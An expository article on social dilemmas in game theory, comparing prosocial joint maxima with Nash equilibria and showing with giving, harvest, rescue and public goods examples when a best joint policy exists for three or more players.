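# Prosocial and Nash policies in social dilemmas: when a best joint policy exists for three or more players

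## What counts as the best policy for a group

In a social dilemma, players who each pursue their own reward end up with less than they could have had together. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, give the example of villagers who share a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree he cuts down, but if they all cut down extra trees, the forest degrades and everyone has less wood. The best-known model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

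Writers on social dilemmas often speak of a "prosocial" or "cooperative" policy, meaning roughly what a player would do if everyone were acting for the group. This assumes that some joint policy is best for the group. The assumption usually looks too obvious to mention when there are two players, but it is less safe with three or more, because a best joint policy always exists in a finite game under one natural meaning of "best" but may not exist under several others.

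### A two-player giving game

Two players each decide whether to give, without seeing the other's choice. Giving lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The table shows each player's net reward (gains minus losses), with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 does not give | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

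This is a prisoner's dilemma in the form that *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses, with a cost *c* and a larger benefit *b*. Here *c* is 1 and *b* is 2.

A policy is a rule for what a player does in each situation, and it can involve chance. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, represent it as a map from states of the game to probabilities over actions. The giving game has only one situation, so a policy is a probability of giving, *p* for player 1 and *q* for player 2. A joint policy is one policy for each player, here the pair (*p*, *q*), and each player randomises privately.

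Player 1 loses 1 with probability *p* and receives 2 with probability *q*, so player 1's average reward is 2*q* − *p*. Player 2's is 2*p* − *q*. If player 1 gives half the time and player 2 a quarter of the time, player 1 averages 0 and player 2 averages 0.75.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player gains by changing their own policy alone. Player 1's reward, 2*q* − *p*, falls as *p* rises, whatever *q* is. So player 1 does best at *p* = 0, and likewise player 2 does best at *q* = 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither player gives and both get a reward of 0. Not giving is therefore each player's Nash policy.

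The two players' rewards add up to (2*q* − *p*) + (2*p* − *q*) = *p* + *q*. This total is largest, at 2, when both players give for certain. That joint policy is the joint maximum, meaning that no other joint policy has a higher total reward. It is not an equilibrium, because a player who stops giving while the other continues gains 1 and reduces the other's reward by 2.

The gap between the prosocial and Nash joint policies can matter a good deal to whoever designs the players. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A designer who asks only that the players reach equilibrium has chosen, perhaps unknowingly, a total payoff of 2 over one of 6.

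### Four meanings of "best"

With a single player, the "best" policy can only mean the one that gives that player the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán points out that with several players, "optimal" is unambiguous only if they all receive the same reward. If their rewards differ, it can mean at least four different things.

The simplest reading is *highest total*, the joint maximum just described, which exists in the giving game. This reading assumes that rewards can be added, so that a point for player 1 counts exactly as much as a point for player 2, and it does not specify how the players split the total.

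A much more demanding reading, *everyone's own peak*, requires a single joint policy that gives each player the highest reward that player could get anywhere in the game. The giving game has no such joint policy. Player 1 gets its peak reward of 2 only when player 2 gives and player 1 does not, while player 2 gets its peak only in the reverse case. This kind of "best" policy can therefore fail to exist even with two players.

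A weaker requirement is that the joint maximum leave every player better off than the equilibrium does. The giving game meets it, since both players prefer 1 to 0, but many two-player games do not. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) distinguishes "collective" dilemmas, in which a higher total is possible, from "Pareto" dilemmas, in which each player would also be better off. In its model, two agents choose whether to explore for a distant reward, and in most of the strictest dilemmas the higher total leaves one of them worse off.

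Under the third reading, each player's policy must be *best for all others*, meaning that, with everyone else's policies fixed, no other policy that player could choose would give any of the others more. In the giving game player 2's reward is 2*p* − *q*, which rises with *p* whatever *q* is, so giving is the best that player 1 can do for player 2. Giving is likewise the best that player 2 can do for player 1, so the joint policy in which both give meets the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where staying silent benefits the other prisoner whatever that prisoner does. A closely related idea, the Berge equilibrium, requires that the others could not give any player more by changing their policies together. *Characterization and Detection of epsilon-Berge Zhukovskii Equilibria* (2014) notes that the Berge equilibrium of the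 prisoner's dilemma is also mutual cooperation.

Even with only two players, the policy with the highest total can differ from the policy that is best for others. Suppose a gift still lowers the giver's payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by only 0.5. Giving is still the best thing each player can do for the other, but every gift now lowers the total by 0.5. The total is therefore highest when nobody gives, and two players who each act purely for the other end up with −0.5 apiece. The two readings agree in the original game because a gift there raises the receiver's payoff by more than it lowers the giver's.

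The last reading, *best for every subgroup*, requires the joint policy to have the highest total for the whole group and for every smaller group of two or more. If groups of one were included, the condition would become everyone's own peak. With two players, the only group of two or more is the whole group, so the condition is the same as the highest total, and the giving game satisfies it trivially.

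### Why a third player makes a difference

With two players, each player has only one other person to serve, so they can always rank their options by that person's payoff. With three players, each option gives payoffs to two other people, and the payoffs alone often don't determine which option is better. For example, payoffs of (3, 0) are better for the first person than (1.5, 1.5) but worse for the second.

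Those pairs come from two three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues constructed. In both, a player who helps loses 1 and produces 3 for the other players. (They add 1 to every reward, which changes none of the comparisons.) In the symmetrical version, each of the other two players receives 1.5. In the cyclical version, the next player round the circle receives the whole 3. Within either version alone, helping is best for all others, because a player has only one way to help and withholding it makes nobody else better off.

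Suppose instead that a player may choose between the two ways of helping. Player 2 is better off if player 1 hands over the whole 3, and player 3 is better off if player 1 splits it. Randomising between the two doesn't give both players their best outcome. A coin toss, for example, gives player 2 an average of 2.25 and player 3 an average of 0.75, less than each would get from the option they prefer. So no policy of player 1 is best for both other players. Both ways of helping still add 3 to the total reward and subtract 1, so any joint policy in which all three players help, in either way, reaches the highest total of 6.

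The cyclical version also shows that the best policy for a subgroup can differ from the best policy for the whole group. If all three players help, players 1 and 2 get a total of 4, but they would get 5 if player 2 stopped helping player 3.

Adding a third player makes this failure possible but not inevitable. In the symmetrical version, the joint policy in which everyone helps has the highest total for the whole group and for every pair, and each player's policy is best for all the others. Whether the failure occurs depends on what the players can do for one another.

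The claim that "a maximal policy may not exist" is false for finite games if "maximal" means the highest total payoff, because a finite list of totals has a largest entry and randomising cannot beat it. The claim can be true on the other readings. In the two-player giving game, no joint policy gives every player their highest possible payoff. With three or more players, a player may have no policy that is best for all the others, and there may be no joint policy that is best for every subgroup. *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (2018) presents a game with three players and two actions each that has no Berge equilibrium, even when players may randomise.

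### How authors use "prosocial"

Most researchers who work with learning agents judge a group's policy by the players' total reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' rewards from a given state onward. In the giving game, the cooperative policy is to give. They attach two caveats to this definition that are worth considering before adding a third player.

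The paper treats the sum of the players' rewards as a natural target for the symmetric games it studies. But people also care about how fairly rewards are distributed, and in other settings a designer may need a different target.

Their other assumption is that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that if a game has several joint maxima, the players can take their parts from different ones and still reach the highest total. This excludes, for example, a version of the giving game in which a lone gift brings the receiver 4, while two gifts interfere with each other and leave each player with 1, as before. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since not giving remains better for each player whatever the other does. The total is now 3 with one giver, 2 with two and 0 with none, so there are two joint maxima, one for each choice of giver. If both players take the giver's part, or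 each waits for the other to give, they miss the highest total. "Do your part in the joint maximum" therefore doesn't tell either player whether to give. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this as a coordination problem on top of the cooperation problem, and leave it open.

In an earlier paper, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) treat prosociality as a matter of degree. They give an agent a weight α on its partner's reward and 1 − α on its own. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 is fully prosocial, and one with α = 1 is selfless. In the giving game, a gift changes the giver's weighted reward by −(1 − α) + 2α, or 3α − 1, so an agent gives when α exceeds one third. An agent can therefore do its part to maximize the joint reward while caring almost twice as much about itself as about its partner.

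Putting more weight on the partner's reward can make the pair worse off. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with α close to 1 may learn a policy that hurts itself and lowers the total reward, as happened above when the giver lost 1 and the partner gained only 0.5. An agent with α at 0.5 or below sacrifices its own reward only if the total goes up. With more than two players, the agent can count either the average or the sum of everyone's reward, and this choice affects how much weight its own reward gets relative to the rest.

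*Altruism, Collectivism and Egalitarianism* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of prosocial player in games where players on a network decide whether to invest in something that also benefits their neighbours. An altruistic player adds to their own benefit a fraction of the summed benefits of the neighbours they care about. A collectivistic player adds the full sum. An egalitarian player adds a fraction of the benefit of the worst-off neighbour only. With one neighbour and the same fraction, the altruistic and egalitarian formulas are identical, because the sum and the minimum of a single number are both that number, so two-player examples can't show the difference between them. With two neighbours, the formulas can differ. Given a choice between benefits of (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) for the neighbours, an altruist in this sense is indifferent, while an egalitarian prefers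 the even split.

Even for two players, though, the sum and the minimum of their rewards differ if a third player makes the choice. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes a controller that gives one unit of reward to one of two agents at each of two time steps. At each step, the sum is 1 and the minimum is 0 whoever gets the unit, so neither measure gives the controller a reason to share. If rewards are totalled over both steps, the minimum is highest when each agent gets one unit. A rule to maximise the worst-off player's reward therefore has to specify the period over which reward is counted.

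*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) also calls behaviour prosocial if it raises the total reward. But it defines a "prosocial equilibrium" as a Nash equilibrium whose total reward is at least as large as that of any other. This works well for the games in the paper, which have more than one equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the main case, two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who forages gets 1 regardless of what the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets a penalty, −6 in the standard setting. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, and hunting together has the larger total.

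In the giving game, the "prosocial equilibrium", meaning the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, would be that nobody gives, because that is the only equilibrium. A player's prosocial policy is better understood as their part in the joint maximum, whether or not the joint maximum is an equilibrium.

### How authors define a social dilemma

Definitions of "social dilemma" vary at least as much, and some of them guarantee by definition that a best joint policy exists. Capraro and Halpern require a game to have exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one joint policy with the highest total payoff, neither involving chance. Every player must also be better off under that joint policy than at the equilibrium. A player cooperates by playing their part in the joint policy and defects by playing their part in the equilibrium. This definition excludes games where two joint policies tie for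 the highest total, so the question of which one the players should aim for doesn't arise. They say that they assume uniqueness for convenience, and that dropping the assumption would complicate what players have to believe about one another.

Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues require more for what they call a strict social dilemma. Whatever the others do, each player must raise the total payoff by cooperating but do better individually by defecting. Everyone must also prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In a partial dilemma, defecting needs to be better for a player only against some choices by the others.

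*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the older two-player conditions for a social dilemma. Each player receives *R* when both cooperate and *P* when both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives *T* and the cooperator receives *S*. The conditions are *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, together with at least one of greed (*T* > *R*) and fear (*P* > *S*). The giving game, with *R* = 1, *P* = 0, *T* = 2 and *S* = −1, satisfies all of them.

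Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, define a social dilemma in two ways, both for any number of players. Under the first definition, a game is a dilemma if the highest possible total payoff exceeds the total at the Nash equilibrium and each player would gain by defecting while the others cooperate. They acknowledge that this definition makes strong assumptions, such as a single Nash equilibrium, so they add a second based on the price of anarchy. Under this definition, a game is a dilemma if the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium is above 1.

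Nearly all of these definitions admit the giving game. The Stag Hunt, with −6 for hunting alone, divides them.

| Definition | Giving game | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Capraro and Halpern | Dilemma | No: more than one equilibrium |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Dilemma | No: hunting together has the highest total and is an equilibrium |
| Willis and colleagues | Strict dilemma | No: the first hunter lowers the total from 2 to −5 |
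| Du and colleagues | Dilemma, from greed and fear | Dilemma, from fear alone |
| Duque and colleagues, incentive to defect | Dilemma | No: nobody gains by leaving a joint hunt |
| Duque and colleagues, price of anarchy | Undefined: 2 divided by 0 | Dilemma: 4 divided by 2 |

The entry is undefined only because of how payoffs are measured. If each player starts with 1, the ratio becomes 4 to 2, and if each starts with 10, it becomes 22 to 20, although the players face the same choice. The ratio can still be useful. Duque and colleagues applied it to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk that its designers had presented as a social dilemma. They found a value close to 1, which means selfish agents were already doing about as well as the group could. A conflict between individual and group interests appeared only after they made spending on climate mitigation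 70 times as effective.

Whether a game fits Willis and colleagues' definition also depends on how group benefit is measured. They observe that the prisoner's dilemma no longer fits if a group is scored by its worst-off member instead of its total. In the giving game, for example, the worst-off player has 0 when nobody gives, and the first gift leaves the giver with −1, so cooperation does not always raise the score. Both players giving still has the highest score, 1, so the best joint policy is the same under either measure.

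For more than two players, the definitions disagree more seriously, over whether universal cooperation must give the highest total payoff. In the two-player conditions, 2*R* > *T* + *S* guarantees that two cooperators have a higher total than one cooperator and one defector. The version for any number of players that Du and colleagues report drops this inequality but keeps the greed and fear conditions and the preference for universal cooperation over universal defection. A game can therefore count as a social dilemma even though its total is highest when some players defect. Willis and colleagues object to earlier definitions on this ground, and they exclude such games by requiring that every cooperator raise the total. Under the looser definition, a player who cooperates may not be doing what is best for the total.

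## Does a highest total always exist?

Every finite game has a joint maximum, however many players it has. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many actions. Three players with two actions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions, and ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million. Each joint action has one total reward, and a finite list of totals has a largest entry.

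Players who randomise cannot beat that entry. Write *W*(*a*) for the total reward of a joint action *a*. If the players choose at random, their expected total is

Σ Pr(*a*) × *W*(*a*), summed over all joint actions *a*.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the expected total is a weighted average of the possible totals and can't exceed the largest of them. In the giving game, for example, the expected total was 0.75 when the players gave with probabilities of one half and one quarter, compared with 2 when both gave for certain. A random joint policy reaches the highest total only if every joint action it might produce has that total.

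The argument still works if the players coordinate their randomising. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, describes a game in which two people want to meet. They get 8 and 10 if both choose place A, 10 and 8 if both choose place B, and nothing if they choose differently. If each tosses a coin privately, they miss each other half the time and the expected total is 9. If they follow one shared coin, they always meet and the total is 18. They would get the same total by always going to A, although the shared coin evens out their expected rewards at 9 each.

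Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a joint maximum "welfare-optimal". They show that it is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other joint policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because such a policy would have a higher total. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be welfare-optimal. In the giving game, the outcome in which only player 2 gives is Pareto-optimal, because any change makes player 1 worse off, but its total is 1, below the maximum of 2.

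### Choosing from a continuous range

A player who sets a price or a quantity has infinitely many options, so we can't find the highest total by checking every joint policy. The extreme value theorem guarantees that a highest total exists if the total is continuous and the set of joint policies is compact. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The proof starts with a sequence of joint policies whose totals approach the lowest number that no total exceeds. Because the set is compact, some of these policies converge to a joint policy in the set. Because the total is continuous, the total at that policy equals that number.

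Nachbar's notes include the Cournot duopoly, a model in which two firms each choose a quantity between 0 and 1. The price is 1 minus the combined quantity, or zero if the combined quantity exceeds 1. If each unit costs 0.1 to make, a combined quantity *Q* (up to 1) earns the firms a combined profit of (0.9 − *Q*)*Q*, which reaches its maximum of 0.2025 at *Q* = 0.45. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 0.3 and their combined profit is 0.18. Any division of the 0.45 between the firms gives the same combined profit, so the game has infinitely many joint maxima.

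The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A highest total can exist even when a player has no best reply, because its existence depends only on the total and not on each player's own payoff. In the Bertrand duopoly, also in Nachbar's notes, firms set prices and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Production is free, and customers buy 1 − *p* units at a price of *p*. A firm's own profit jumps when it undercuts its rival. If the rival charges 0.4, the firm has no best price, because for any price below 0.4, a slightly higher one that is still below 0.4 earns more. But the combined profit is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the lower of the two prices. This total doesn't jump, and it reaches a maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5.

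Compactness also matters in finite games if the group maximises something other than the total. Albrecht and colleagues define a "fairness-optimal" joint policy as one that maximises the product of the players' expected rewards. In the earlier example, a controller gives one unit of reward to one of two agents at each step. Over a single step, the product is 0 if the controller picks either agent with certainty, but if it tosses a coin, each agent expects 0.5 and the product is 0.25, so randomising beats every deterministic choice. A best policy still exists, because the random policies of a finite game form a compact set and the product is continuous.

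### Nash's theorem

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. One joint policy "counters" another if each player's part in the first is a best reply to the other players' parts in the second. An equilibrium is a joint policy that counters itself. Any mixture of two best replies to the same joint policy is also a best reply, so the set of policies that counter a given joint policy is convex (it contains everything between any two of its members). Because expected rewards are continuous, if a sequence of joint policies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the policies. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some joint policy counters itself.

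Both existence results hold for any number of players, but they need different things. A joint maximum needs one function, the total, to have a highest point. An equilibrium needs every player's reward to be as high as that player alone can make it, all at the same joint policy, and without randomising there may be no such policy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The total is always 0, so every joint policy is a joint maximum. Yet for every pair of definite choices, the loser would rather have switched. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. (Randomising does not rescue every solution concept in this way, since some finite games have no Berge equilibrium even with it.)

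Nash's theorem also guarantees nothing about the total at an equilibrium. Nash points out that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player gets the same reward at every equilibrium, but this need not be true in other games. Finding a good equilibrium can be hard even when finding the joint maximum is easy. Given a complete table of rewards, anyone can find the highest total by adding the players' rewards in each entry and taking the largest sum. Albrecht and colleagues report that deciding whether the same table has an equilibrium with at least a given total is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

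### Games played over time

In a Markov game, players move through a set of states. Their joint action in each state determines their rewards and the probability of reaching each next state. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Even with finitely many states and actions, such a game has infinitely many policies, since a player may randomise differently in every state and may also react to the past.

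Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that two players who each pursue the sum of their rewards are equivalent to one "super-agent" that controls both. The same holds for any number of players. The super-agent chooses the joint action and receives the total reward, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker acting over time.

For example, suppose three villagers share a forest that holds 9 units of wood. Each day a villager either takes 2 units or grabs. If all three take 2, the forest grows back overnight. If anyone grabs, the grabbers split whatever the others leave, and the forest is gone for good. Let γ be 0.5. A controller who directs all three villagers gets 6 today and keeps the forest if they show restraint, or 9 and no forest otherwise. If *V* is the value of a standing forest under the best policy, then

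*V* = max(6 + 0.5*V*, 9),

which gives *V* = 12, from permanent restraint.

The controller can also find this value by repeated correction. It starts with a guess of 0 for *V* and puts it into the right-hand side, which gives 9. Putting in 9 gives 10.5, and putting in 10.5 gives 11.25. The error at least halves each time, because γ is 0.5. In any finite game with discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single value for each state. Because there are finitely many joint actions, at least one achieves the maximum in each state, and the controller picks one that does.

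Garrido-Merchán gives the general result that, if all players receive the same reward and see the state, some joint policy that uses no randomness and depends only on the current state is at least as good as every other. This applies to a social dilemma if each player's reward is replaced with the sum of all players' rewards. The controller's policy then splits into one policy per player, because its choice in each state is a list of individual actions. A villager's part is "take 2 while the forest stands". If several joint policies tie for best, the players still have to coordinate on one of them.

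The villagers' joint maximum is not an equilibrium, because restraint is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 to each of them but a lone grabber gets 5. Everyone grabbing is an equilibrium, because each villager then gets 3 and would get only 2 by holding back. An equilibrium always exists in games of this kind, which Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, introduces with the example of firms competing for a market period after period. Garrido-Merchán credits Fink and Takahashi, both in 1964, with extending Nash's result to discounted games, using policies that depend only on the current state. The controller's method of repeated correction does not extend in the same way. A state may have several equilibria with different rewards, so each correction needs a rule for choosing among them, and even then the errors may not shrink.

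The number of players does affect how much computation is needed. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million joint actions in every state, and each additional player doubles that number.

### Players who see different things

The split into individual policies can fail if the players don't all see the state. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door, and a penalty if they enter different doors. Both receive the same score, so the best joint policy for the total is the one with the highest expected score.

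A controller who saw both signals would send the rescuers to the same door every time, for an expected score of 6. The rescuers cannot do this themselves, and if each follows their own signal, they split up 32% of the time. With a split score of −2, following the signals is still their best joint policy, with an expected score of 5.36. With the same signals but a split score of −20, following them would score −0.4 on average, so the rescuers do better to ignore them and always enter the same agreed door, which scores 0 on average. The expected score from following the signals is 6 minus 0.32 times the penalty for splitting up, so the agreed door is better once that penalty exceeds 18.75.

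A best joint policy exists here too, although its expected score is lower than the controller's. Each rescuer has only four rules that don't involve chance (follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left, always go right). That makes 16 pairs, one of which has the highest expected score. The same argument covers any finite game of fixed length. If play never ends, discounting makes the distant future count for so little that the extreme value theorem applies.

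Proving that a best joint policy exists is harder when there are infinitely many possible observations. Control theorists study such problems as "teams", groups whose members share one objective but act on different information. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) proves that a best team policy exists under mild technical conditions, both when everyone acts once and when some players' actions affect what others later see. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) weakens the conditions for players who act once on independent observations, requiring only that the objective be continuous in the actions and that mild compactness conditions hold. It also gives a counterexample with still weaker conditions in which no best team policy exists.

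Even when a best joint policy exists, it can be hard to find. Suppose that at each of three steps a player sees one of two signals and chooses between two actions. The choice may depend on every signal so far, so a policy must specify an action for each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible signal histories. Each player therefore has 2^14 = 16,384 possible policies. Two such players have about 268 million joint policies, and three have over 4 trillion.

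In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman showed that no shortcut avoids this growth in general. They studied how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy reaches a given expected total when the game lasts fewer steps than it has states. For a single controller who sees the state, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For two or more players with private observations, the problem is NEXP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in a class whose solutions may take exponential time even to check, and no polynomial-time method can solve it.

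Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to cover a grid with tiles, subject to rules about which types may be neighbours. The grid's size is given as a number, so a few digits can specify an enormous grid. In the game, each of two players privately learns one position on the grid and names a tile for it. They lose 1 if their answers break a rule, or if they name different tiles for the same position. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether their best expected total is 0 therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

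If the players' observations together reveal the state, the 2000 proof needs three players, one of whom sees everything but can do nothing, and it leaves the two-player case open. In a longer 2002 paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that the problem is just as hard for two players, even under this condition.

Garrido-Merchán notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the problem back into the single controller's, but communication in general does not guarantee this. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified special classes of problem, some solvable in polynomial time, and found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied. According to Garrido-Merchán's survey of known results, the general question becomes undecidable if play has no time limit,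 meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

### A harvest that is always worth delaying

A best joint policy exists in all the games so far, even those where nobody can find it, but some infinite games have none. Suppose a group can harvest a shared resource once, on any day *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Harvesting on day *t* gives a total reward of 3(1 − 1/*t*), and never harvesting gives 0.

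| Day of harvest | Total reward | Total discounted at 0.9 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 0.00 |

Without discounting, waiting one more day always raises the total, so no day is best. The totals approach 3 but never reach it. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the expected total is still below 3 and waiting until some later day gives a higher total.

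The total jumps at "never harvest", so the extreme value theorem does not apply. As the group plans to harvest later and later, its policy approaches "never harvest" and its total approaches 3, but never harvesting gives 0. Excluding "never harvest" doesn't help, because the set of policies then no longer contains this limit and so is not compact. Nachbar gives two one-player examples with the same two defects. In both, a player names a number and wins a billion dollars with that probability. If the number must be below 1, there is no best choice, because a higher one is always available. If 1 is allowed but pays nothing, there is still no best choice.

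The group can still get as close to 3 as it likes. A harvest on day *t* falls short by 3/*t*, so any harvest from day 300 onward is within 0.01 of the limit. If the totals in a game have an upper bound, then for any margin above zero, some joint policy has a total within that margin of the lowest such bound. If the harvest were worth *t* instead, the totals would have no upper bound, so no joint policy could be called nearly best.

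With a discount factor of 0.9, a harvest on day *t* is worth 0.9^*t* × 3(1 − 1/*t*), which is highest on day 4, at about 1.48. Discounting removes the jump because a very late harvest is now worth almost as little as no harvest. The best day moves later as the group becomes more patient. At 0.99, days 10 and 11 tie for best, and at 0.999 the best is day 32. Without discounting, a deadline would also restore a joint maximum, on the last permitted day.

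Duque and colleagues define the price of anarchy with the highest total as its numerator. Their general definition allows a discount factor of exactly 1 in games that never end, in which case there may be no highest total, as in the harvest example. The least upper bound on the totals, which is 3 in that example, would work instead. Endless waiting is not a problem in InvestESG, which ends after 100 years.

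The harvest example has no highest total for any number of players, since even a single owner of the resource faces the same totals and has no best day. With two players, however, an equilibrium is possible. Suppose they split the harvest equally, and it takes place on the first day either calls for it. If both plan to call on day 10, neither gains by changing plans alone, since calling earlier shrinks the harvest and calling later makes no difference. The same is true of any other day they both choose, so the game has infinitely many equilibria even though it has no joint maximum.

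## The three-player public goods game with one shared good

The harvest had no joint maximum because the group could always gain by waiting another day. A public goods game in which each player either contributes or doesn't is finite, so it must have a joint maximum. With three players, a contribution that raises the group's total payoff can lower the combined payoff of two of its members.

Each of three players has one token and decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor of *r*, the multiplier, and the players split it equally, including those who gave nothing. If *m* players contribute, everyone receives *rm*/3. A contributor's net reward is therefore *rm*/3 − 1, and a non-contributor's is *rm*/3. With *r* = 2, the net rewards are:

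| Contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 3 |

Capraro and Halpern describe the same game for any number of players and also let players contribute only part of their money. They include each player's starting dollar in the rewards, so every reward is 1 higher than here, but this doesn't change how the rewards compare.

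A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets 2/3 of it back from the pot, so contributing lowers their payoff by 1/3 whatever the others do. They get −1/3 instead of 0 if nobody else contributes, 1/3 instead of 2/3 if one other player does, and 1 instead of 4/3 if both do. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

Each contributed token costs the group 1 and returns 2, so the total payoff reaches its maximum of 3 only when all three players contribute fully. But each player would do better by withholding while the other two contribute, which pays 4/3 instead of 1. This conflict also arises with two players, as in the giving game.

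Contributing is also best for all the other players, because each token contributed gives each of them 2/3 and a player has no other way to help them. For the same reason, full contribution is a Berge equilibrium. Both results hold for any positive multiplier *r*, but whether full contribution is also best for every subgroup depends on the size of *r*.

### When a token benefits part of the group

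Take a game with *n* players and pick out any *k* of them. If one of the *k* contributes a token, that player pays 1 and each of the *n* players receives *r*/*n*. The *k* players together receive *rk*/*n*, so the token raises their total only if

*rk*/*n* > 1.

This means that *r* must exceed *n* for a single player, but only 1 for the whole group. The game is a social dilemma when *r* is between 1 and *n*.

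A two-player game has no other cases, because the only groups are one player alone and both players together. A third player adds pairs, and a token raises a pair's total only if *r* is above 1.5. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) similarly notes that extending the prisoner's dilemma beyond two players creates cases between "the other" and "all others", which are the same in a two-player game.

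With *r* = 1.2, a token helps the whole group but not a pair:

| Contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |

Suppose player 1 counts player 2's reward as much as their own and ignores player 3's. Contributing a token costs the pair 1 and returns 0.8 to them, so player 1 withholds it. If player 1 counted all three rewards equally, the token would return 1.2 to the group, and player 1 would contribute it. Player 1 acts partly for someone else in both cases but makes opposite choices.

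If all three players are contributing and players 1 and 2 stop, their combined reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Player 3's reward falls from 0.2 to −0.6, and the group's total falls from 0.6 to 0.2. At *r* = 2, a single player can still gain by withholding, but withholding can't raise a pair's combined reward. If players 1 and 2 stop, their combined reward falls from 2 to 4/3.

At *r* = 2, full contribution gives the whole group and every pair their highest totals. At *r* = 1.2, no joint policy does this, a failure that can occur only with three or more players. Each pair gets its highest total, 0.8, only when its two members withhold and the third player contributes, but the whole group gets its highest total only when everyone contributes.

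### Agreements that a coalition would break

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their policy alone. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) defines a strong equilibrium as one in which no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing their policies together while everyone else's policies stay fixed.

The public goods game has no strong equilibrium at either multiplier. A strong equilibrium must leave no coalition, including the whole group, with a change that all its members would prefer. Any such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the only candidate is that nobody contributes, but all three players would do better by contributing together. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (Nax and Perc, 2015) states the same result for every *r* between 1 and *n*. The two-player giving game has no strong equilibrium either,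 so this failure doesn't require a third player. The condition is demanding, and *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) describes having a strong equilibrium as not "usual".

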